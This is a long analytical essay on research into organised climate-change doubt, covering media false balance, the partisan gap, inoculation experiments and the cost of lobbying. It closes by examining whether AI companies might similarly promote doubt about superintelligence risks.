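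The petition's organisers argued that anyone trained in science can assess the evidence, and that 31,000 dissenters disprove a consensus. Many signatories were no doubt sincere, but the number doesn't measure what share of scientists agreed with the petition, because the organisers counted only those who did. The wording was also narrower than most readers would have assumed. Signatories denied there was convincing evidence of "catastrophic" heating, so someone who accepted human-caused warming but expected it to be mild could sign. Psychologists have since used the petition in experiments on misinformation.

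The reports of Singer's Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change could also easily make readers think that scientists had split into two camps of similar size, because both it and the IPCC published thick reports under nearly the same name. The panel's 2009 volume ran to more than 800 pages and reprinted the petition's list of names, but only a few dozen people had worked on the report. The IPCC selected 831 experts for the assessment it began the following year.

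### False balance in the newspapers

This mattered largely because journalists reported it. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading US newspapers had covered the causes of global warming. They found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 and sampled about every sixth one, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with the human contribution.

They classed 53% of the 340 as balanced, meaning the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% gave both views but emphasised the human role, 6% presented only the human role, and the last 6% emphasised doubt. Contrarians rarely dominated a story, but roughly equal attention was enough if the aim was to make the science look undecided.

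Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the scientific assessments year by year and found a significant difference in every year from 1990. This comparison is too strict on reporters in the years before the IPCC's 1995 report, when they could fairly give weight to natural explanations of the warming so far. But the difference was still significant in every year from 1996 to 2002, when reporters no longer had that excuse.

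In *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had its own stake in how newspapers quoted contrarians, called the study a case for censorship. The blog Inkstain (2008) made a better criticism. It accepted that false balance was a problem, but objected that the two researchers had confused scientific findings with what governments ought to do. They had also counted stories as biased for balancing calls for mandatory action against calls for caution, though people can disagree about that without misreading the science.

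Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports that a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found the same newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the science by 2005 and 2006. A larger update in 2021, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, covered 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and found that about nine in ten represented the human role in climate change accurately. Its lead author, Lucy McAllister, told Planet: Critical that the imbalance had moved to coverage of how to respond, which now gave opponents of action more space than relevant experts.

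### Who got into the news

Studies of balance start from published articles, but the sociologist Rachel Wetts started from 1,768 press releases about climate change. She used plagiarism-detection software to look for their text in nearly 35,000 articles from three national newspapers. Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) reports that about 14% of releases opposing climate action got coverage, compared with about 7% of those supporting it. Releases from business coalitions and trade associations got coverage 16% of the time, compared with 2.9% for those from scientific and technological organisations.

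Only a tenth of the releases opposed action, so the 14% is based on about 25 successes. Far more releases supported action, so most of those that got coverage probably did too. Reporters may also have picked the opposing ones because they were unusual. The software detects copied words whether the reporter endorsed them or quoted them to rebut them. Wetts did establish that opponents got more coverage per release, which is an advantage for a small network.

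The most disputed measurement tracked people instead of documents. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate researchers. The contrarians were drawn from speakers at Heartland's conferences, contributors to the imitation IPCC reports and people profiled by DeSmog. The researchers counted how many of about 100,000 media articles named someone from each group, then repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets and for the 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper on climate change.

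| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 from each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
| 386 from each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 1% |
| 224 from each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
| 224 from each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

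The 49% that newspapers reported depends on including politicians and businesspeople, and on counting blogs. The bottom row comes closest to showing whether the serious press preferred contrarian researchers to eminent climate scientists, and by that measure it did not. Still, the 224 scientists had 7.6 times as many citations, so the contrarians got far more coverage than their research would explain.

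Judith Curry, a climate scientist who was on the list, attacked the study in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* (2019). She objected to comparing scientists with politicians and journalists, and to relying on DeSmog. She also pointed out that the list included Scott Denning, who supports the IPCC's conclusions and had gone to a Heartland conference to say so. These are sound objections. The selection also favours the result, because people got onto the contrarian list by being publicly prominent and onto the other by being cited in journals. Greenpeace's best-known campaigners would probably also get more news coverage than the average oceanographer.

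Peter Wood of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning group with no connection to the National Academy, called the list a blacklist in *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*. Alexander Petersen had invited that charge by saying in a press release that it was time to stop giving these people visibility. A count of articles can't justify that advice, because it doesn't show which of the 386 had said anything false.

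Petersen, Vincent and Westerling replied in *Addendum* (2020), conceding that the mixed membership of the contrarian group was the study's most significant limitation. Eight people had qualified for both lists, some through confusion over names, and the researchers had kept all eight as contrarians. They also stressed that they had counted mentions without checking whether each article praised or criticised the person.

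### From denying warming to attacking solutions

Counting names doesn't show what anyone claimed. Coan and colleagues' 2021 program sorts contrarian claims into five main categories: it's not happening, it's not us, it's not bad, solutions won't work, and the science or the scientists are unreliable. They applied it to about 4.6 million paragraphs from 20 think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs, and used it to link the think tanks' claims to their donors.

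In the early years of the data, think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked scientists or their work. After 2008, when a climate law became likely, they consistently attacked solutions more often. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House prepared to vote on a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies do harm. Throughout the period, blogs concentrated on discrediting the science and scientists. Strict denial made up a minority of the claims even at the start, so a reader looking only for claims that the Earth isn't warming would have missed most of the activity.

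Contrarian claims on Twitter had a different emphasis again. *Augmented CARDS* (Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues, 2024) adapted the program to tweets, because the original did much worse on them than on blogs. Applied to more than five million tweets from the second half of 2022, the adapted program classified 15.5% as contrarian on an average day. More than half of the contrarian claims were conspiracy theories or attacks on people in the climate debate.

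How far to trust such figures depends on the program's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that really make the claim) with recall (the share of tweets making the claim that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a program flags 100 tweets as conspiracy theories, is right about 60, and misses 60 others. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. The real program had an F1 of about 0.81 at telling contrarian tweets from the rest, but only about 0.53 at identifying the particular claim, so its breakdown of tweets by claim is rough. In a smaller set that experts labelled by hand, attacks on people and conspiracy theories made up 45% of the contrarian tweets, so they are clearly common, whether or not they are a majority.

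The newest version of the program is much more accurate, with an F1 of 0.85 even on the most detailed claims. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applies it to thirty years of speeches in the US Congress. Since 2021, members have been about five times as likely to attack climate solutions as they were in the mid-2000s. They added these attacks to outright denial, which did not fall sharply. After allowing for other factors, the researchers put the chance of a contrarian claim in a climate speech at 9.5% for Republicans and 0.8% for Democrats. Local fossil fuel jobs and donations from fossil fuel companies also made such claims slightly more likely.

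Other researchers have found the same emphasis elsewhere. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that, in more than 13,000 climate posts members of Congress wrote on X in 2021, conservatives tended to stress costs, feasibility and other countries' responsibilities rather than deny the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, analysed 12,058 videos from 96 YouTube channels. According to Skeptical Science, what the group calls "New Denial" rose from 35% of the climate denial it found in 2018 to 70% in 2023. The group counts claims that warming is harmless as new denial, whereas Coan and colleagues count them as an older form, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

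These counts also include some true claims. Coan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 categories included some mainstream opinions, such as doubts about capturing and burying carbon, and they revised the categories for the later study. A senator who says a carbon tax would raise petrol prices is right. An investigator can use the programs to decide where to look and to see when the arguments changed, but still has to check whether a particular claim misleads.

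### The US Energy Department's 2025 report

In 2025 contrarian scientists gained a way to influence policy without newspaper coverage. The US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers to review climate science: Curry, the climate scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that he did so shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular climate review. Curry says at least four of the five were on Petersen's list.

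Most of them are far better qualified than Seitz was. Christy and Spencer built one of the main satellite records of temperature, and they corrected it in 2005 when other scientists showed that an error was hiding some of the warming. The five argued that climate models exaggerate warming, that it will do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that cuts in US emissions would make little difference, but they did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Their report therefore belongs to the later style of argument, which is harder to refute briefly.

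More than 85 climate scientists replied in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They concluded that the five had chosen evidence selectively, misrepresented some of the papers they cited, and produced a report unfit for making policy. The National Academies found separately that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Wright had written in the report's foreword that he exerted no control over its conclusions, and the five had invited comments. Both may be true, but Wright had a good idea of what they would conclude because they had been publishing their views for years.

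The department released the report on 29 July 2025, the same day that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its endangerment finding (Energy Central, *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*). The 2009 finding states that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and is the legal basis for federal limits on them. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin cited the report to justify the proposal. The public had not known until that day that the group existed. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged in its complaint that when the *New York Times* asked one member in early July about his role, he described himself only as an "unpaid person" available to the department.

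The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the Energy Department's climate working group under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet openly and include a balance of views. Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the law covered the group but refused an injunction because he found no irreparable injury. The department disbanded the group, and the Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation. The plaintiffs called this conceding liability, but E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government's lawyer told the judge he had no concessions to present.

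On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the department had broken the law. The government had argued that the group was exempt because it merely exchanged facts and information. According to a news report that the International District Energy Association (2026) reposted, the department did not dispute that the group's meetings had been closed to the public and its membership unbalanced. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* notes that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

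The judge ruled on procedure, not on whether the report was accurate, and a committee that meets in secret can still be right. But the case forced the department to hand over the group's records within months, whereas outsiders waited decades for Exxon's. Investigators can now compare what the five wrote to each other with what they published.

The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026. The report had helped justify the proposal, but the agency based the final rule on legal arguments about its powers under the Clean Air Act, not on the report's science. Perhaps the scientists' criticisms and the lawsuit had made the report a liability, or perhaps the agency's lawyers had always thought the legal argument was safer.

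## Testing whether organised doubt widened the partisan gap

Contrarian claims reached newspaper readers and members of Congress, but that alone doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. The effect researchers most often attribute to the campaigns is the US partisan gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a given belief. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) cites Gallup polls in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to worry about global warming by 1 percentage point in 1989, 27 points in 2001 and 44 points in 2016.

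The claim is that the partisan gap would now be smaller if companies, trade associations and think tanks had never organised to promote doubt and American politics had otherwise gone as it did. For this to be true, the doubt must have reached voters, directly or through other people. It must also have affected Republicans more than Democrats, because a campaign that made everyone equally doubtful would have left the gap unchanged.

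The campaigns can't easily explain all of the widening. Between 1989 and 2016 the share of worried Republicans fell by 26 points, from 66% to 40%, and the share of worried Democrats rose by 17, from 67% to 84%. About two-fifths of the change came from Democrats growing more worried, the opposite of what the sponsors wanted. Some of the widening may also have come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds. Gallup interviews different people each time, so the gap grows if worried Republicans leave the party and unworried Democrats join it.

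### The case that the campaigns did it

In the best-known account, *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap argue that companies and conservative think tanks produced the doubts, conservative media and Republican politicians repeated them, and Republican voters adopted the view of leaders they trusted. Using ten years of Gallup polls, they found that the public divided along party lines, as Congress did. More educated Democrats were more likely to accept the science, but among Republicans this relationship was weaker or reversed.

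Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so the education result suggests that Republicans who rejected the science had heard their side's arguments and didn't just lack information. But those Republicans would also have heard more from Al Gore. Carmichael and colleagues add that the polls weren't paired with data on news coverage, weather or scientific reports, so they show the division but not what caused it.

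Hmielowski, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *An attack on science?*, came closer to identifying a mechanism by surveying the same Americans twice. People who used more conservative media came to trust scientists less, and people who trusted scientists less were less certain that the planet was warming. Surveying people twice helps establish whether the media use or the distrust came first, but it can't fully separate a channel's effect from people's reasons for choosing it. Someone already losing trust in scientists may look for a channel whose coverage fits that distrust.

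Carmichael and colleagues tried to explain why opinion changed over time. They combined 145 polls from 14 organisations into a quarterly index of concern for each party from 2001 to 2014. They then tested whether changes in concern followed changes in the weather, the economy or the number of climate stories in various outlets. The table gives some of the results as standardised coefficients. A value of +0.5 means that when coverage rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, concern rose by half a standard deviation.

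| What changed | Democrats' concern | Republicans' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in the *New York Times* | +0.59 | No clear link |
| Stories on ABC, CBS and NBC | No clear link | +0.74 |
| Stories on PBS, the public broadcaster | +0.54 | −0.74 |
| Stories on Fox News | No clear link | No clear link |
| Stories on Rush Limbaugh's radio show | +0.39 | −0.24 |
| Economic output | +0.68 | No clear link |
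| Unemployment | No clear link | −0.63 |

The Limbaugh result fits the claim best. When Rush Limbaugh, the country's most famous conservative radio host, talked more about climate change, Republicans became less concerned about it and Democrats more concerned, so the partisan gap widened from both sides. Carmichael and colleagues call the Republican response an echo chamber and the Democratic one a reaction against a hostile source.

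The rest of the table supports the claim less. Fox News, which critics blame more than any other outlet, had no clear link with Republican concern. Radio coverage explained 10% of the variation among Republicans, while the economy and war deaths together explained 52%. The equal and opposite figures for PBS and the commercial networks also look suspicious. All four broadcasters probably covered climate change at about the same times, and a regression can produce large offsetting numbers for variables that move together.

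With only 54 quarters of data, the researchers couldn't test media and the economy in the same model, so they couldn't check whether Limbaugh's apparent influence was partly the effect of the recession. They counted stories without recording what each one claimed. Their series begins in 2001, when the gap was already 27 points, so it can't show how the gap began. They also didn't measure what companies or think tanks were doing. Even if Limbaugh changed his listeners' minds, linking that change to organised doubt would still require tracing his material to a campaign.

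### Why the United States stands out

Party and ideology are among the strongest predictors of climate scepticism, as Rode and Ditto (2021) note in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, but most of the research behind that finding was American. If conservatism alone made people reject climate science, conservatives in every country would reject it.

In *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (2018), Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding surveyed more than 5,000 people in 25 countries. The link between conservatism and climate scepticism was weak in most countries, and stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any other. They concluded that little in conservatism itself leads people to reject the science, and that American political culture encourages people to judge the science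 by their politics.

This is good evidence against a purely psychological explanation, but weaker evidence that the campaigns widened the gap. The United States had the largest campaigns, but it also has two parties that divide on almost everything, a big fossil fuel industry and high emissions per person. A comparison in which one country stands out can't separate their effects. A better test would measure the strength of organised denial in each country and check whether conservatism is more closely linked to climate doubt where denial is stronger.

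Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives in the United States who took in more political news were more sceptical about climate change but no more sceptical about evolution. Many conservatives reject both, so general hostility to science can't explain the difference. Something in the political news led conservatives to doubt climate science in particular. In Tesler's international data, the United States was the only country where interest in politics predicted both scepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals.

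Tesler's result is well supported, because the comparisons across subjects and across countries agree. But "political news" includes both contrarian experts and ordinary politicians, and researchers' main dispute is over which of them mattered.

### The rival explanation: voters followed the parties

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think that researchers have overrated the campaigns. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analysed who appeared in newspaper and television stories about climate change. Party politicians were far more visible than organised sceptics. Democrats appeared more often than Republicans and consistently favoured action, while Republican messages remained ambiguous for many years. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, promised to cap emissions.

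Republican voters moved away from Democrats on climate change before Republican leaders took a clear position, which is hard to explain if the voters were copying their leaders. Merkley and Stecula argue that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats. They saw Gore and other Democrats calling for action and concluded that people like themselves should oppose it.

Merkley and Stecula tested this in *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They also used a computer program to measure how often the news carried messages from each party and from other possible influences. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. They then ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website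 that pays people for small tasks, and took the results as further evidence that the cues cause the scepticism.

Other work fits their account. *Framing Climate Change* (Stecula and Merkley, 2019) found that language stressing scientific uncertainty or the cost of action declined in three leading newspapers and the Associated Press between 1988 and 2014. The partisan gap was growing in those years, so false balance in the mainstream press is a poor explanation for its later growth. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) found that coverage increasingly featured politicians and gave less space to scientists.

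In an experiment by Zhou (2016), Republicans and independents who leaned Republican became more sceptical after reading messages in favour of action on climate change. This is what a reaction against the other side might look like, but it shouldn't be taken as the usual response. Later research on factual corrections has found that most people move at least slightly towards the facts, although the improvement often fades or gives way to what their party's politicians and media tell them.

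Merkley and Stecula's time series also has a weakness, since a rise in Republican scepticism could be a response to either Democrats or think tanks if both speak up at the same time. Democrats talk about climate change most when a bill or treaty is near, and Coan and colleagues found that think tanks stepped up their warnings when a climate bill appeared in Congress. Merkley and Stecula's count of news stories would also tend to miss talk radio, the only conservative source that Carmichael and colleagues linked to Republican concern.

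Stecula and Merkley point out that in 1997, eight years after the Global Climate Coalition began work, Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to see climate change as a serious problem. That autumn, President Bill Clinton and Gore campaigned for a treaty, while the coalition and its allies advertised against it. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate, and their paper *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (2000) reports that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart. The timing suggests that eight years of organised doubt had not already divided the parties, but it doesn't show whether Republicans were reacting to Gore or to the advertisements.

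### Wider polarisation and dislike of the remedies

Both accounts have to allow for Americans dividing by party on many subjects. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, describe the climate gap as growing alongside general polarisation. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar patterns for other environmental problems. If the parties also drew apart over problems that no oil company was trying to play down, part of the climate gap would probably have appeared without organised doubt.

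That comparison is imperfect because conservative think tanks also disputed other environmental problems, as shown by the books Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman counted. Guber's polls therefore show that climate change was not a special case, but they can't be used to estimate what would have happened without organised opposition.

Megan Mullin also said, in a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that political messages, economic interests and policy preferences shape people's opinions, which then shape what they believe about the science. She thinks most people assume the reverse, that the public judges the science and then chooses a policy. A conservative who dislikes energy taxes has a reason to hope that the problem is not real. On the same programme, the communication researcher Graham Dixon described an experiment in which conservatives became more accepting of climate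 change when a message emphasised free-market solutions, while telling them about the scientific consensus made little difference.

Organised campaigns could also have worked through people's dislike of the remedies, since the coalition had turned its message towards cost. If people reject science because they fear the policy, advertisements about the price of petrol could have produced doubt about warming without mentioning the science. An investigator who counts only attacks on the science might miss this effect. But some people would have disliked energy taxes no matter who had warned them.

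### Did the campaigns move politicians first?

The strongest reply to Merkley and Stecula is to accept most of their findings but argue that, if voters took their views from politicians, the politicians may have got their material from organised sceptics. When Senator Chuck Hagel quoted an industry-funded estimate on the Senate floor, a count of news sources would have recorded a Republican senator and no trade association. Organised sceptics could therefore have supplied much of what appeared in the news while rarely being named in it.

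*Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) supports the idea that politicians influence news coverage. In its causal model of public opinion from 2001 to 2013, news coverage affected public concern, but the coverage itself depended largely on what political leaders were saying and on the economy. Publishing scientific information had no effect on the public.

Experiments also show that Republican politicians can change what people believe. Tesler found in a national survey experiment that Americans would be less sceptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* describes a 2018 experiment in which people of either party were more likely to believe facts about the climate when a Republican stated them.

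In The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, the same researchers wrote that they thought they could see the same thing happening in the polls. Between 2017 and 2018, the share of Republicans who said humans were causing global warming fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought scientists agreed about it fell from 53% to 42%. The researchers thought Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, had probably contributed by publicly rejecting climate science. If about 300 Republicans answered each year, chance alone could move such a figure by 8 points, so the 11-point fall is probably real but the 5-point fall may be due to chance. The polls also don't show that Pruitt caused either fall.

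The evidence for the earlier step, in which the campaigns influenced politicians, comes mostly from documents. Frank Luntz's memo and William O'Keefe's account of his weekly meetings in Congress are evidence of intent and contact, but politicians may ignore advice, or follow it because they already agreed. Farrell also compared contrarian writing with speeches in Congress and found no discernible rise in similarity.

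Influence may also have run from voters to politicians. A Republican who accepted the science in 2010 had to worry about losing a primary to someone who didn't. To show that the campaigns changed politicians' positions, a researcher would need to find out when particular politicians were briefed or funded and compare their later statements with those of similar politicians who were not. Until someone does that, the link is only a reasonable inference from the documents.

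In *Debate*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula argued that there was little evidence that the misinformation reached the public directly. George Marshall, founder of the British charity Climate Outreach, agreed that oil companies and think tanks may not have created climate denial by themselves, but thought their arguments had filled a gap before other people could. He added that counting messages treats them as equally persuasive, though a confident performer with a good story will usually persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

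### What happens when people read the doubt

Researchers can test Marshall's point about persuasiveness by choosing at random who reads a misleading message. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the message, not from the kind of people who seek it out.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames in the Face of a Climate Change Denial Counter-Frame* (2016), by McCright, Charters and colleagues, was an early test with nearly 1,600 US adults. Participants read an argument for action based on the economy, national security, Christian duty or public health. Some also read a message denying that climate change was a problem. The arguments for action had little or no effect. The denial message lowered belief in climate change, trust in climate science and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives.

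Sander van der Linden and three colleagues then asked whether they could protect people through inoculation, which means warning them of a misleading argument and showing how it misleads before they meet it. Their 2017 paper, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, describes an experiment with 2,167 Americans recruited online. Some participants learned that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Some saw the Oregon petition. Everyone estimated the percentage of scientists who agreed, both before and after.

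| What participants saw | Change in their estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | +0.5 |
| The 97% figure and a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% figure and a detailed rebuttal, then the petition | +13 |

The petition cancelled almost all of the benefit of the true message. A brief warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the benefit. A detailed warning, which explained that under 1% of signatories had a background in climate science and that some of the names were fake, preserved about two-thirds. The warnings worked about equally well for Republicans, independents and Democrats.

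The result in the middle row would have been enough for a campaign that only had to make the science look undecided. But the experiment measured what people thought scientists believed, not people's own beliefs or the policies they supported. It also provides little evidence about whether one side is more easily misled, which is the important question for the partisan gap.

John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested this in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). In an experiment with 714 Americans, a news story that gave a contrarian equal space lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, most of all among strong supporters of free markets. In another experiment, 392 people read about the Oregon petition. Free-market supporters became less likely to accept human-caused warming, while people who were wary of free markets became more likely to.

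Readers who learned beforehand how the trick worked did not split this way. Cook and colleagues illustrated the use of fake experts with an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors. Because the example had nothing to do with the climate, it could warn people about the tactic without criticising their politics.

### Later tests

A follow-up by Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden, *Combatting climate change misinformation* (2020), found that inoculation still protected people a week later, but it had only 151 participants. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2024), Tobia Spampatti and colleagues showed real examples of climate disinformation to people in a sample of 6,816. Belief in climate change fell by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 44th percentile,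 and the six inoculations tested offered almost no protection.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Spampatti and colleagues mostly gave participants broad messages, for example about trust in scientists, and then showed them several false claims. Van der Linden's team instead rebutted the one petition that participants were about to see. Inoculation seems to work best when the person giving it knows which argument is coming, and that is harder to know outside a laboratory.

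The consensus message also has less effect than the 20-point rise suggests. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The message corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree and slightly increased their own belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

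There is therefore good evidence that reading organised doubt makes people less accepting of climate science, at least for a while. The American experiments also give fair evidence that the effect is larger on the political right. How much these messages contributed to the 44-point gap can only be inferred, because the experiments measured the effect of one reading and nobody knows how many such messages people read. If a contrarian's message were twice as persuasive as a politician's but appeared in a tenth as many stories, its total effect would be a fifth as large. Estimating the total effect requires both Merkley and Stecula's evidence on the number of stories and the experiments' evidence on the effect of each.

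### From opinion to policy: the 2009 climate bill

A campaign can also stop a law without changing public opinion. In *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, Dunlap and Brulle (2020) attribute the lack of effective US limits on carbon to political donations and corporate lobbying as well as doubt about the science. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on Waxman–Markey, the failed 2009 bill to cap emissions.

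Meng and Rode needed to find out which companies wanted the bill to fail. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains that US firms must report what they spend on lobbying, but their public statements don't reliably show which side they are on. Meng and Rode used share prices instead. At the time, people could bet on the bill in a prediction market, and the price of a bet gave a running estimate of the bill's chances of passing. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, a summary from their research group, describes how they checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when those chances improved.

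If the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of passing rises from 40% to 50% and a coal company's shares fall by 1% relative to the market, then at that rate certain passage would lower the company's value by about 10% compared with certain defeat. Meng and Rode compared such estimates with each firm's spending on lobbying. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that companies expecting to gain from the bill spent more in total, but lobbying by those expecting to lose was more effective per dollar. In a game-theoretic model of lobbying, the bill had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying and a 42% chance with it.

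The expected cost of the lobbying is the fall in the bill's chances multiplied by the damage the bill would have prevented:

expected cost = (0.55 − 0.42) × damage prevented = $60 billion

Dividing $60 billion by 0.13 gives about $460 billion, the climate damage that the law would have prevented by this estimate. Meng and Rode valued that damage with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by each extra ton of carbon dioxide. The expected cost would be $30 billion if the true harm per ton were half as large, or about $23 billion if lobbying had cut the bill's chances by only 5 points. The $60 billion is an average over what might have happened. The cost would have been the full $460 billion if lobbying had certainly killed the bill, and nothing if the bill would have failed anyway.

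The share prices and spending figures are real data, but the 55% comes from a model of how lobbying works, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without lobbying. The direction of the result is therefore easier to believe than the exact number. The method also can't show what a privately owned company such as Koch Industries stood to lose, because it has no publicly traded shares.

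The 13 points cover every kind of lobbying on the bill. Spending reports don't distinguish a power company that asked for free emission permits from one that told senators the planet wasn't warming. Coan and colleagues' counts suggest that the opponents' public arguments had moved towards cost by then.

It is even harder to establish whether the partisan gap helped to defeat the bill. Republican senators had reason to fear voters who rejected the science, and organised doubt may have created more of those voters. But Mullin told the Niskanen Center that she was not sure public opinion has to drive policy changes at all. Senators from coal states also had reasons to vote against the bill whatever voters thought about the science.

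## Checking whether the comparison with AI holds

The climate record helps an investigator judge AI companies only where the two cases are alike. Seth Baum drew his distinction between intellectual and politicised scepticism in 2018, while writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He asked whether companies might one day promote doubt about its dangers, as tobacco and oil companies had done about the dangers of their products. He took no side on whether the dangers of superintelligence were real.

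### Baum's forecast

Companies have generally promoted doubt about a risky product only when profits were at stake, and in 2018 it was unclear how profitable advanced AI would be. Baum found only hints of a campaign. Some academics were playing down talk of superintelligence, perhaps because earlier hype had hurt their field. In 1973, for example, a critical report had led a British research council to slash its AI funding. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had publicly doubted the danger. But nobody was running advertisements, and personal attacks were rare. One sceptic apologised for printing a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump.

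Of 45 projects to build AI that can reason across many subjects, only two dismissed the risks. Baum did not find this very reassuring, because ExxonMobil's scientists had accepted the science that the company's advertisements disputed.

If AI companies did promote doubt, he expected it to work better than it had for tobacco or oil, for four reasons:

1. **The experts build the product.** Outside scientists assessed cigarettes and fossil fuels, but the people who understand AI best have a stake in it. Baum compared this to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer.
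2. **Honest sceptics are plentiful.** Many computer scientists doubted that superintelligence was possible, without any industry money, and a company could quote them.
3. **The uncertainty is hard to resolve.** Nobody can safely test a technology that might cause a catastrophe by existing.
4. **The companies own information channels.** Google, Facebook and Baidu could shape what people read in ways that oil companies never could.

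He also described an alternative in which companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

The motive is much stronger now than when Baum wrote. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Mulgan (2026) reports in *The AI distraction machine* that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. That is nearly five times what the Global Climate Coalition recorded spending in its whole existence. But the lobbying covers every subject the companies care about, and most of it may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Large sums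 are also going into super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on US elections.

Baum's first reason has not turned out as he expected. The companies do employ many of the leading experts, but a good number of them are now among the best-known people raising the alarm. His fourth reason is accurate as a description, since the same companies run search engines, social networks and now chatbots. But an investigator would still need evidence that the companies use these channels to spread doubt.

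### What researchers think

By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that most recent warming was likely due to greenhouse gases. That judgement rested on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, because carbon dioxide lets sunlight through and absorbs heat. Predictions about AI depend on ideas about intelligence, which is much less well understood, so Baum thought researchers were less likely to reach a consensus.

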